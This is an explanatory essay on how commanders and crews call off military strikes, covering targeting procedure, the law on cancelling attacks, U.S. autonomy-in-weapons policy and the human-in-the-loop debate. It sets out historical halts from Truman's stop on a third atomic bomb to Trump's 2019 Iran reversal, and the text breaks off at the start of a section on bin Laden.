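# When commanders call off strikes: human moral judgement in military targeting and how automation changes it

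## How a strike is planned and where a person can stop it

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, with which weapon and when. In a modern air force, analysts, engineers, lawyers and commanders may spend weeks on a single target before an aircraft takes off, and any of them can object. The crew can also object, in some cases until a few seconds before the weapon lands. A halt is a decision to cancel, suspend or divert a strike already planned or under way, made by a person with the power to do so.

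Many strikes are halted for practical reasons, such as cloud or a broken aircraft. Presidents, generals and pilots have also stopped validly authorised strikes because killing the civilians at risk seemed wrong to them. A moral intuition is a quick judgement of this sort, reached without working through a rule or a calculation. People who rely on moral intuition can stop a strike that was sound on the facts and the law (a mistaken halt) or let through one they should have stopped (a missed halt). Armed forces now also use decision-support systems. This software finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the formal decision to a person, but the faster it works, the less time anyone has to object.

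### From nomination to impact

In a hypothetical case, an armed group runs its radio network from the upper floor of a house in a town, and the staff of an air headquarters organised like an American one want to bomb the house. It will still be there next week, so they can use deliberate targeting, in which they choose, study and approve a target in advance.

An intelligence analyst nominates the house as a target. Colleagues build a file of satellite pictures, intercepted calls and informants' reports, and a board of officers decides whether to put the house on the target list. Any member can delay the decision by asking for more evidence. The board also checks the no-strike list, a register of civilian sites that forces should not hit. Its entries can be out of date, according to *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, a 2025 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The board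 relies on the intelligence file, which covers only past events.

Identification starts here and continues until the end. Someone has to establish that this is the right house and that the radios are still inside. The usual American standard is reasonable certainty, so a target can be misidentified even when everyone does the job properly.

A specialist then predicts how many civilians a given weapon will harm at this target, which is called collateral damage estimation. The American method has five levels. The specialist draws a circle around the aim point, as wide as the weapon's effects reach, and looks for civilian buildings inside it. If she finds any, she tries a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or another angle of attack to shrink the circle. She estimates deaths only at the fifth level, when houses remain inside the circle whatever she does. She multiplies the floor area affected by the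 number of people likely to be there per unit of area at that hour, and then by the share of them she expects to die. In an invented example, 200 square metres of housing with one person per 25 square metres holds eight people. If she expects a quarter of them to die, she records an estimate of two deaths.

The figure of two is an average for houses of this type, so it does not account for a family that arrived this morning. Palantir, a data contractor that has played a key role in the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, sells software meant to narrow this gap. Its engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that their tools can flag people passing through an area whom targeting staff would otherwise struggle to account for. The software's collateral check searches a set radius around the target for schools, hospitals and housing. The customer chooses the radius, the number of checks and most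 of the data, so careless choices can cause the software to miss civilian buildings near the target.

The estimate also determines who may approve the strike. If the predicted number of civilian deaths exceeds a limit called the casualty cut-off value, the strike needs approval from a higher level. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American cut-off was thirty, and anything above it went to the Secretary of Defense. Commanders have set far stricter limits at other times. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told the magazine that planners of the 2015 campaign in Syria could not attack some targets without complete certainty of zero collateral damage. The planners told him that approval could take more than 45 days. The same article cites a report that the Israeli military raised its threshold in Gaza from one civilian to fifteen for each high-level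 Hamas operative. That figure is second-hand, and it describes how many deaths the military would accept, not the number above which a superior must decide. The Israeli military says that its analysts make the final decision and that their decisions comply with the law.

A cut-off value is an administrative device that changes how many senior people review a strike. A strike can be lawful even if its predicted toll is above the cut-off, or unlawful with a toll below it if the target is trivial.

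In the legal review that follows, a judge advocate, the American term for a military lawyer, reads the same file and assesses whether the house is a lawful target and whether the attack would be proportionate. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, though whether anyone can calculate this is disputed. The lawyer can only advise the commander, who makes the decision, but a lawyer who objects can usually stop a strike in practice because few commanders want that advice on record against them.

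A strike must be approved by a commander with authority for that target and its predicted toll. Early in the war in Afghanistan, Deptula said, the four-star general at the head of US Central Command had to approve each bomb. A commander at that level can stop any strike but sees the least at first hand. He may have only a photograph, a paragraph on why the house matters, and a predicted toll of two. If someone lower down made an error, the general is probably relying on it. The commander or his advisers therefore need to know where their intelligence comes from, whether or not software has sorted it, as Lyngaas pointed out in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (CNN, May 2026).

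Planners then assign the strike an aircraft, a weapon and a time, and enter it in the order for the day's flying. This seemingly clerical step changes what happens if nobody speaks up. Without the commander's signature the strike would have lapsed, but once it is scheduled it goes ahead unless someone challenges a decision that superiors have already taken.

The final check happens when the aircraft is overhead. The pilot or weapons officer watches the house through a targeting camera, and a drone may send video to the headquarters, where a duty officer, a lawyer and the commander can follow it. Any of them can have the attack stopped, the commander by giving an order and the crew by not releasing the weapon. They can see people in the street and on the roof, often as pale shapes on an infrared picture, but they can't see who is inside. Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, argued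 in an article on unmanned aircraft that under the law a human at the end of the chain is still expected to make the final assessment of proportionality. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites him as an early example of how allied officers talked about the human role.

Then the crew releases the weapon. A bomb dropped from 6,000 metres takes about 35 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance, and in that time a person on foot can cover some fifty metres. A laser-guided bomb can still be diverted as it falls. It follows a spot of laser light that somebody holds on the target, so the operator can move the spot to open ground and the bomb will follow if it still has the height and speed to turn. Careful crews pick that ground beforehand. An ordinary satellite-guided bomb flies to the coordinates stored in it, and nobody can stop it after release.

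### Less time, or no view

Suppose the target is a van with a rocket launcher, found twenty minutes ago and likely to disappear in another twenty. The staff cannot wait for the next day's order, so they use dynamic targeting, meaning attacks on targets found or confirmed too late for the planned cycle and decided in minutes or hours. American officers describe the sequence as find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The questions are the same as for the house, but the people answering them share one room or radio net and answer almost at once. The collateral estimate is quicker, the lawyer reviews the strike while others are still working on it, and approval and the last look happen together. Commanders often delegate authority in advance because a request sent up to a general would come back too late.

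This has mixed effects on the chance of a halt. The person who decides is watching live pictures, unlike the general with the slide, but no one has spent days learning who lives in the street and when the school closes. In June 2025 a US Air Force squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada tested software that gives dynamic targeting teams recommendations in real time. The software was meant to reduce their mental load and speed up parts of the sequence.

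Crews under these conditions are often permitted but not ordered to fire, which makes it procedurally easy to stop. In 2010, Houston Cantwell was flying F-16s over an Afghan town where gunmen were attacking an American convoy. He judged that bombing the gunmen would have been lawful, but he and his wingman dropped nothing because they worried about the people in the surrounding buildings.

Artillery strikes are especially hard for a person to stop on moral grounds when they are scheduled. Scheduled fires are artillery, missile or air attacks fixed in advance for a set time and target. For these, a gun crew receives a direction, an elevation, a type of shell, a number of rounds and a time. The target may be twenty kilometres away behind a ridge. In the US Army, anyone at the gun who sees something unsafe can stop the firing, but the crew can see only the gun, so a gunner who would object to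 the strike may not know of any reason to. The officers who wrote the fire plan, perhaps the day before, know about the target, as does a forward observer or drone operator if the plan provides for one. If it doesn't, nobody is watching the target when the shells arrive, and shells cannot be diverted in flight.

### The duty to cancel

Calling off a strike can be a legal duty as well as a matter of conscience. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers both the planning of an attack and its cancellation. Paragraph 2(a) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. Under paragraph 2(b), an attack that has already been decided on "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent"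 that the objective is not a military one, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Paragraph 2(b) does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack, so it applies to the pilot, the drone crew and the duty officer as well as the planners. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend. That reading is sensible, but it also means that an army can reduce the number of people bound by the duty by arranging its work so that few have either. The duty begins only when a reason to stop "becomes apparent". The drone operator who sees children walk into the yard is under the duty at once, while the gunner behind the ridge can fire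 the whole schedule without breaching it because nothing becomes apparent to him.

Judging proportionality means comparing the harm and the military advantage that a reasonable commander would have foreseen from the information available at the time. A strike may therefore have been lawful even if it unexpectedly killed forty people, or unlawful even if by luck it killed nobody. The law does not specify how much advantage justifies a given number of deaths.

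More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, Iran and India are also outside it. The rule still binds them as customary law. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law lists both proportionality and the duty to cancel among the rules that bind every state, and the United States accepts proportionality as customary law. In practice, though, American forces get these obligations from orders, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

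### Directive 3000.09

The most important policy for automation is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023 is the current public version). Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department never defines "appropriate", which Lyngaas noted leaves the word open to interpretation. The vagueness is probably deliberate, since the same requirement has to cover both a ship's missile defence and a drone used to hunt one man.

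The department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which are designed so that operators can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but every tank of a given model does not.

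Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this for urgent military need. Supervised systems are exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks and fire at objects, not people. Every system must have controls that a trained operator can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

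Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023). It also does not apply to systems that are not weapons. A program that proposes the radio house to an analyst and hands the result to a human staff can therefore fall outside it, even if everyone who handles the proposal afterwards accepts it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for closing that gap by treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

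It is not entirely clear whether the directive has changed in 2026. According to Lyngaas, it was still in effect in May. On 5 June President Trump, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) ninety days to issue an update, with a review every year after that. In July Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave January 2023 as the date of the last revision. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 text remains the latest publicly known version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have updated the directive without publishing the new version.

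Trump's memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A person can monitor and correct a system without having chosen the target. The memorandum includes no instruction to keep or drop the phrase about human judgement.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually discuss these arrangements in terms of a loop, meaning the decision cycle. The standard definitions come from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, which DiNapoli, an American army lawyer, quotes. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets but uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets while an operator monitors it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without human input.

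The practical difference is again what happens when the person does nothing. A weapon with a human in the loop waits for approval, so an operator who hesitates halts the strike, at least temporarily. With a human on the loop, the operator has to notice the problem and intervene before the weapon attacks. With a human out of the loop, people can stop the strike only before they switch the weapon on.

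DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop using the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", mainly because the right term depends on which process one means. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping distance from the car ahead. He makes the same argument about the drones that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside manned fighters. Some would say that a pilot who gives such a drone a general order is on the loop, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, has counted a human who only gives the initial order as out of it. DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement. An officer who approves a target every few seconds without opening the file is as much in the loop as one who studies it for a week. He would prefer a standard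 of meaningful human control, applied from the development of a target onwards. His criticism is right, but the terms remain useful for the narrow purpose of specifying whether a strike goes ahead if the human does nothing.

American doctrine is moving between these categories. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting manual but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and its article *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a new chapter describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. Elsewhere the manual warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for what they strike. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for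 critical operational decisions. Both may be accurate, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future.

### Four reasons for a halt

A record that a strike was stopped seldom shows why. Whoever stopped it may have doubted the facts, no longer sure that this was the right house or that the radios were in it. A rule, such as the law of proportionality, a no-strike list or a casualty cut-off value, may have forbidden the strike. The reason may have been political, such as fear of escalation, of angering allies or of bad press. Or it may have been moral intuition, a sense that killing these people would be wrong whatever the file contained.

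The best way to tell apart the reasons for stopping a strike is often to ask what would make the person resume. Better information removes doubt. A superior can approve a toll above the cut-off, though no superior can make a disproportionate attack lawful. Political reasons change from week to week. A moral intuition may persist through all of these changes. It can be hard to separate from the legal rule on proportionality, because a commander must judge whether deaths are excessive and many people will do so by feel. Someone who stopped because the law seemed to forbid the attack was following a rule, even if the thought came quickly.

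In the invented example of the house, the estimate is two deaths, and the colonel on duty may approve strikes with up to five. Four minutes before release, the drone's camera shows a family carrying bedding into the building next door, including a small child with a pillow. The colonel says "abort". She has four reasons: she has seen the child, the revised estimate of seven deaths is above her limit, she doubts that anyone would move a family in beside a radio station that was still working, and she knows her government opens ceasefire talks the next morning. The log entry is "estimate exceeded", because nobody will question that reason.

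Suppose that within ten minutes a general approves the higher figure after a fresh legal review, an intercept confirms that the radios are in use, and the talks collapse. If the colonel still refuses to order the aircraft back in, the child with the pillow probably decided the matter, but if she gives the order, the child did not. Real cases rarely include such a test, and the people involved have motives for the reasons they give. An officer is safer citing a limit, while a politician writing a memoir may look better by claiming to have acted on conscience. Later sections sort each case by these four reasons and by how much of the evidence comes from the person who made the decision.

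## Strikes cancelled by heads of government and senior commanders

Heads of government and senior commanders can stop almost any strike their forces plan, and the people around them often write down what they say when they do. These decisions therefore tend to leave more evidence than those of pilots and gun crews, although its quality varies. When Harry Truman halted the atomic bombing of Japan, a cabinet colleague recorded his reason the same day he gave it. David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force in 1982, did not explain why he held fire on a transport plane until an interview years later.

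### Truman and the third atomic bomb

On 25 July 1945 the US Army ordered its bombers in the Pacific to drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki. Under the order, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*, they were to drop further bombs on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff", so nobody needed to ask President Truman again. Officers on Tinian, the island where teams assembled the bombs, relied on this authority for the second attack. They moved it forward a day because of the weather forecast, without consulting anyone in Washington, according to Wellerstein (2020) in *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs*. On 9 August the crew could not see Kokura through cloud or smoke, and bombed Nagasaki instead.

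The next day Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, sent a memo to George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. Groves (1945) expected to ship the last parts of another bomb from New Mexico on 12 or 13 August and to have it ready for the first good weather after 17 or 18 August, about a week earlier than planned. Marshall wrote at the bottom, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Further atomic attacks now required Truman's order, whereas before they would have gone ahead unless he intervened.

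Truman told his cabinet about the halt the same day. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce and a former vice president, wrote in his diary that Truman had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing because "the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible", and that he disliked killing "all those kids". The historian Alex Wellerstein, who reproduces the entry among the documents for his book, believes Wallace's account (Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*). The account is second-hand, but Wallace wrote the entry at once, and Marshall's note independently confirms that the order existed.

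On 8 August Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed Truman on the destruction of Hiroshima, and Truman spoke of his "terrible responsibility", according to a collection of documents published by the National Security Archive. American codebreakers had intercepted a Japanese report that put casualties in the city at 100,000, which may be where Truman got his number.

Wellerstein argues in *What You May Not Know About Truman* that until 8 August Truman probably believed Hiroshima was a military base, and that he had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki. The main evidence is Truman's journal for 25 July, in which he wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, "and not women and children". Most scholars doubt that Truman understood the plan this way, but Wellerstein takes the journal literally. He told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had found no evidence from the time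 that Truman even saw the final strike order. An absence of documents is weak evidence, as Wellerstein partly concedes when he calls his conclusions interpretations. Barton Bernstein, an earlier historian of the bomb, similarly read Truman's later remark about children as a belated recognition that the bomb had killed huge numbers of civilians.

Other historians explain the order politically. Japan had just offered to surrender on condition that the emperor kept his powers, and a third bomb might have wrecked the negotiations. Truman may also have wanted to take back control from generals who had used the second bomb without asking him. Any of these motives would have produced the same order, but the case for a moral motive is stronger because Truman kept raising moral objections to the bomb in private. At a classified meeting in July 1948, when military leaders were pressing him for access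 to atomic weapons, he told them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and that it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people.

His horror did not extend to conventional bombing of civilians. The first major firebombing of Tokyo, in March 1945, killed more than 100,000 people in one night, about as many as he now refused to kill with an atomic bomb. American aircraft bombed Osaka again in mid-August, the last of a series of attacks that killed 15,000 people there, according to The Japan Times (2020).

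The halt was also fragile. Groves telephoned Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory in New Mexico, and told him not to ship the plutonium core. But on 10 August and again on the 14th, Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific, recommended Tokyo as the next target. On the 13th Stimson suggested that shipments might resume, while a general and one of Groves's colonels discussed by telephone how to use atomic bombs to support an invasion. Wellerstein estimates that planners might have saved up about a dozen bombs for this.

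By the middle of 14 August Japan had still not accepted the American terms. According to a British embassy telegram published by Unredacted (2017), Truman said with regret that he saw no alternative to ordering an atomic attack on Tokyo. Three weeks earlier he had written in his journal that the United States could not drop this bomb on "the old Capitol or the new", meaning Kyoto or Tokyo. Japan surrendered a few hours after the conversation reported in the telegram.

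Moral intuition best explains Truman's order of 10 August to halt atomic bombing, but he was ready to override that intuition after four days without a surrender. The halt probably saved nobody directly, because the war ended before a third bomb could have reached Japan even on Groves's original timetable. It also did no measurable harm. Had Japan fought on, any harm from the halt would have depended on whether a third bomb could shorten the war, and army intelligence judged on 12 August that atomic bombs would not be decisive within the next thirty days.

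Nagasaki is a stronger candidate for a missed chance to call off a strike, though historians still disagree about it. Bernstein and Martin Sherwin have argued that leaders in Washington could have avoided the bombing if they had kept tight control of the bombs, since Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough to bring about a surrender. Robert Maddox disagrees, arguing that Japanese hardliners could have explained away a single bomb.

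Groves later claimed some credit for holding back the third bomb. In his account, which appears in the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* (2023), he recommended a delay to give Japan time to surrender, and Marshall agreed to wait until noon on 13 August. When the deadline passed and Groves could reach neither Marshall nor Stimson, he decided on his own authority not to ship the bomb. Marshall supposedly told him some days later that he was glad. Wellerstein rejects the claim because records from August show that Groves did everything he could to get the bomb ready and was one of a group of generals who wanted to increase the pressure to use it.

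### Two reasons for sparing Kyoto

Truman and Stimson had already removed Kyoto from the target list. It was the planners' first choice in May because it was large and no one had bombed it. Stimson wanted to spare it, Groves objected repeatedly, and Truman sided with Stimson at the Potsdam conference in July.

The two men each wrote about their conversation within a day or so, but they recorded different reasons. Stimson wrote in his diary for 24 July that he had made a strategic argument, that bombing Kyoto would cause such bitterness that the Japanese might never be reconciled to the Americans and might turn to the Russians. He added that Truman agreed emphatically. In his journal for the 25th, Truman wrote about not killing women and children, and about what the leader of the world "for the common welfare" could not do. Perhaps each man wrote down the part that mattered to him. Either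 document alone would give a clear but misleading account of why Kyoto was spared.

Sparing Kyoto also put other people in danger. The planners needed another backup target in the same part of Japan, so they added Nagasaki, even though its hills made it less suitable and it had a prisoner-of-war camp. The bomb immediately killed at least 39,000 people there by the National Security Archive's count, and more than 70,000 by Wellerstein's.

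### Ivry and the aircraft from Athens

In October 1982 Israel's defence minister, Ariel Sharon, and its chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, wanted the air force to shoot down a plane carrying Yasser Arafat, chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). On 22 October two PLO sources told Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Arafat would fly from Athens to Cairo the next day in a private cargo plane. Mossad sent two agents to the airport to confirm this, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *New Book Reveals Israeli Attempt to Assassinate Arafat*.

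The agents reported that they had seen Arafat, but Ivry was not convinced. "It wasn't clear to me why Arafat would be flying to Cairo," he told the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, as quoted in Ynetnews' *New book*. Israeli intelligence knew of nothing Arafat needed to do there, and a cargo plane seemed too undignified for someone of his status. Ivry asked Mossad to check again. The agents again identified the man as Arafat and said he had grown a longer beard to mislead people.

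The plane took off at 4.30 in the afternoon, and Eitan ordered Ivry to shoot it down. Ivry sent up F-15s but told the crew not to fire without his approval. They found the aircraft over the Mediterranean, read its tail number, recognised its blue and brown markings and asked for permission to engage. The Jewish Independent's *Arafat's hidden victory* (2018) recounts that everyone in the bunker under Tel Aviv expected Ivry to say yes. He told the pilots to keep the plane in sight and wait, but he could delay only until it reached Egypt.

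At 5.23 a new intelligence report reached the bunker. The passenger was Fathi Arafat, Yasser's younger brother, a paediatrician who looked like him and had founded the Palestinian Red Crescent Society. He was taking thirty wounded Palestinian children to Cairo for treatment. They had survived the massacre in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut the month before. Ivry ordered the fighters home, according to Bergman's article, which Serbestiyet reposted as *How Arafat eluded Israel’s assassination machine*.

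Ivry held back because the facts were in doubt. The crew had found the right aircraft, but the agents at the airport had misidentified the passenger. Ivry cannot have been waiting because of the children, since he learned of them only from the report that settled the matter. He also did not tell Bergman that killing Arafat would have been wrong. *Asharq Al-Awsat*, paraphrasing Bergman's book *Rise and Kill First*, adds that Ivry had feared the operation would count as a war crime, and that Sharon and Eitan promised to take the legal responsibility. If so, he was also concerned about the law. Either way, he might well have given permission to fire if the passenger had turned out to be Arafat, travelling with only the plane's crew.

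Waiting 53 minutes after take-off saved everyone on the plane and did Israel no harm, since the man it wanted was somewhere else. The story is detailed and plausible, but the several newspapers that repeat it all depend on Bergman, who relied partly on Ivry's own memory decades later. Sharon and Eitan had died by the time Bergman's book came out in 2018, so they could not reply. Bergman also admires Ivry. His article *The Israeli heroes who thwarted attempts on Arafat's life* praises Ivry as one of several officers who prevented operations that could have killed innocent people.

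Bergman found a comparable decision by a head of government. Before the invasion of Lebanon in June 1982, Sharon supported a plan to blow up a stadium where PLO leaders would gather. Opponents of the plan failed to change his mind and went to the prime minister, Menachem Begin. One told him that, "aside from the morality", the whole world would turn against Israel if its part became known, according to Ami Magazine's *Killing Arafat*. Begin cancelled the operation, and Sharon obeyed and turned to planning a war. There is no way to know whether the moral or the political argument persuaded Begin.

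### Baghdad after the Al Firdos bombing

In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders restricted a whole category of attacks after one killed civilians who were using a Baghdad building as an air-raid shelter. American F-117 aircraft bombed the building on 13 February because the coalition believed it was a military command bunker, which American planners called Al Firdos. The attack killed 200 to 400 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *30 Years After Desert Storm*.

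Colin Powell, then the most senior American military officer, wrote in his 1995 memoir, *My American Journey*, that he and Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, afterwards began to review the targets more closely before each day's missions. The main reason he gave was that, more than a month into the war, he saw little point in continuing to bomb central Baghdad or in hitting the empty headquarters of the ruling Baath party yet again.

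It is hard to say what this review stopped, because attacks on Baghdad had already declined in some respects. The United States launched 86 cruise missiles at the city during the war, 57 of them in the first two days, so a quiet week in late February does not by itself show that Powell and Schwarzkopf were refusing targets. The war ended on 28 February, only fifteen days after the bombing.

Political concerns best explain this case. Television had shown the world the bodies from the shelter, and any further attack on the city now risked serious political damage for little military gain. Powell may also have been horrified by the deaths, but his explanation does not depend on that. A commander who sees almost no value in a target will accept almost no civilian deaths to destroy it, whether his concern is the law, his conscience or the news coverage.

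### Trump and Iran in June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Donald Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites for that night and then called them off. He wrote on Twitter the next morning that he had asked how many people would die, that a general had answered 150, and that he had stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand because it was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

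Trump's claim that he stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand is doubtful. He told NBC News that the aircraft had not yet taken off, which is hard to reconcile with that timing unless ships were going to fire first. The New York Times had reported that planes were already in the air. The estimate of 150 deaths is also doubtful. According to the same newspaper, Pentagon lawyers had produced it as a worst case that didn't account for the time of day. The military planned to strike before dawn, when fewer people would have been at the sites.

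John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, had pressed for the attack and was furious. In his memoir, *The Room Where It Happened* (2020), he writes that the number was largely guesswork and reached Trump through a White House lawyer, John Eisenberg, not a general. Bolton thought the president had settled the matter with his advisers earlier that day and had no good reason to reopen it. He calls the reversal the most irrational thing he ever saw a president do.

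Bolton nevertheless confirms that Trump spoke that evening of 150 deaths and of a response out of proportion to the loss of a drone. He also reports that Trump complained about too many body bags. Bolton was hostile to Trump and wanted the strike, so he had no motive to invent a humane reason for stopping it. His account is therefore better evidence than Trump's tweet of what Trump said, although neither can establish why he said it.

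Trump seems to have compared 150 lives with a machine and felt that the exchange was wrong. His phrase "not proportionate" is closer to the requirement in international law that a state acting in self-defence keep its overall response proportionate than to the targeting rule of proportionality. The targeting rule counts only harm to civilians, and the targets were radar and missile sites, where many of the dead would have been soldiers. Trump did not claim that lawyers had told him the strike was unlawful.

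Moral intuition therefore best explains the cancellation, although Trump also had a political reason. He had promised voters fewer wars in the Middle East, and politicians have electoral as well as moral reasons to avoid deaths in war. His later conduct is compatible with either motive. He imposed more sanctions within days. In January 2020 he ordered the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, but by then a rocket attack in Iraq had killed an American contractor, so there was an American death to weigh against those a strike would cause.

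The halt spared whoever was at the three sites, possibly far fewer than 150 people. Critics such as Bolton argued that it damaged deterrence. They could cite the attack on Saudi oil plants that September, which Washington blamed on Iran, though nobody can show that a strike in June would have prevented it.

### Halts in the wars since 2023

On 11 October 2023, four days after the Hamas attack on Israel, Israeli aircraft were in the air awaiting orders for a large pre-emptive attack on Hezbollah in Lebanon, according to The Wall Street Journal. President Joe Biden urged the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to stand down and consider the consequences, and the attack did not go ahead. Biden's reason was political, as he wanted to avoid a regional war. Israel still fought a major campaign against Hezbollah a year later.

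On 24 June 2025, hours after Trump had announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, Israeli aircraft were on their way to bomb Iran in response to missile fire. Trump publicly told Israel not to drop the bombs and to bring its pilots home. Netanyahu's office later said that Israel had destroyed one radar installation and refrained from further attacks after a call with Trump. Trump had no authority to cancel the strike, but he used his influence to limit it, and his stated concern was the ceasefire.

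Both halts may have saved civilians, but neither is good evidence of moral intuition. Recent decisions are also harder to examine than Truman's, which a member of his cabinet recorded in a diary later left to an archive. Most of what the public knows about the 2023 and 2025 decisions comes from officials briefing reporters and leaders' own announcements.

### Petrov and the Okinawa story

Writers on nuclear war often cite two other episodes as proof that one person's conscience can stop a catastrophe. Neither fits.

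On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre for early-warning satellites near Moscow. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he also had a gut feeling.

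Petrov's intuition was about whether the missiles existed. He had no strike to cancel, since his job was to report what the satellites detected, and other people would have decided how to respond. His judgement may still have been extremely valuable, but it is a good example of refusing to believe a machine, which is a different ability from refusing to kill.

John Bordne, a former US Air Force mechanic, said that crews on Okinawa received an order to launch nuclear cruise missiles on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. By his account, the senior officer at the site, Captain William Bassett, found the order suspicious because American forces were not at the highest state of alert and most of the targets were not in the Soviet Union. Bassett stalled until the crews received a new order to stand down. Aaron Tovish published this account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*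 in 2015, four years after Bassett's death. Other veterans of the missile unit then told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the incident had not happened.

Without a document from the time, the story is too weak to rely on. Even if it is accurate, it describes Bassett stopping because the order looked like a mistake, so it belongs with strikes halted over doubtful facts.

### How far these cases can be trusted

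People with authority do stop strikes, sometimes against pressure from senior colleagues and with very little time left. Marshall's note is enough to show that Truman did, even without Wallace's diary. Motives are much harder to establish, because only the person who made the decision can report them directly, and that person has the most to gain from a flattering account.

A remark that someone else wrote down the same day is more reliable than a memory, because the speaker cannot adjust it once the outcome is known. A private remark is usually more reliable than a public one, though a president may also want to impress his cabinet. Agreement from an opponent, such as Bolton, makes an account more credible. Ivry's interview has none of these advantages, but it is credible because he claimed only to have doubted the intelligence, when he could have claimed to have acted on a moral principle.

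Even an honest leader may be wrong about his own motives. Truman knew of a surrender offer, a second attack he may not have expected, and a figure of 100,000 dead. He might sincerely have named the children as his reason without knowing whether he would have given the same order if Japan had not offered to surrender.

The cases people remember exaggerate how often a leader's doubts turn out to be right. People remember Ivry's decision because the plane was carrying thirty wounded children. If Arafat had been aboard and had landed safely in Cairo, the same hesitation might have been remembered only in complaints about a timid commander, or forgotten. The remembered cases also leave out leaders who felt uneasy about a similar casualty estimate but approved the strike anyway, since few people write about that in a memoir. Without knowing how often this happens, we cannot calculate from these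 cases how likely a leader is to stop a strike that he should stop.

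## Halts that let a target escape

Ivry's hesitation did Israel no harm, because Arafat was not on the plane. Other officials have held back from striking real enemies, who went on to direct attacks. In 1998 and 1999 American leaders three times declined to fire cruise missiles at Osama bin Laden, whose organisation, al-Qaeda, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001. On the first night of the war that followed, American commanders did not bomb a building that they believed sheltered the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. In 2003 Israel chose a bomb too small to bring down the house where the leaders of Hamas were meeting, and they survived. Critics argue that such restraint leads to more deaths than it prevents.

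### Bin Laden in Kandahar, December 1998

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Two weeks later the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan but missed bin Laden, who then began to change his sleeping place often. American vessels stood by in the Arabian Sea and could fire again within a few hours of receiving target data, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter of the official inquiry's 2004 report. The CIA relied heavily for that data on a group of Afghan tribesmen, who were good at reporting where bin Laden was but could not predict where he would be.

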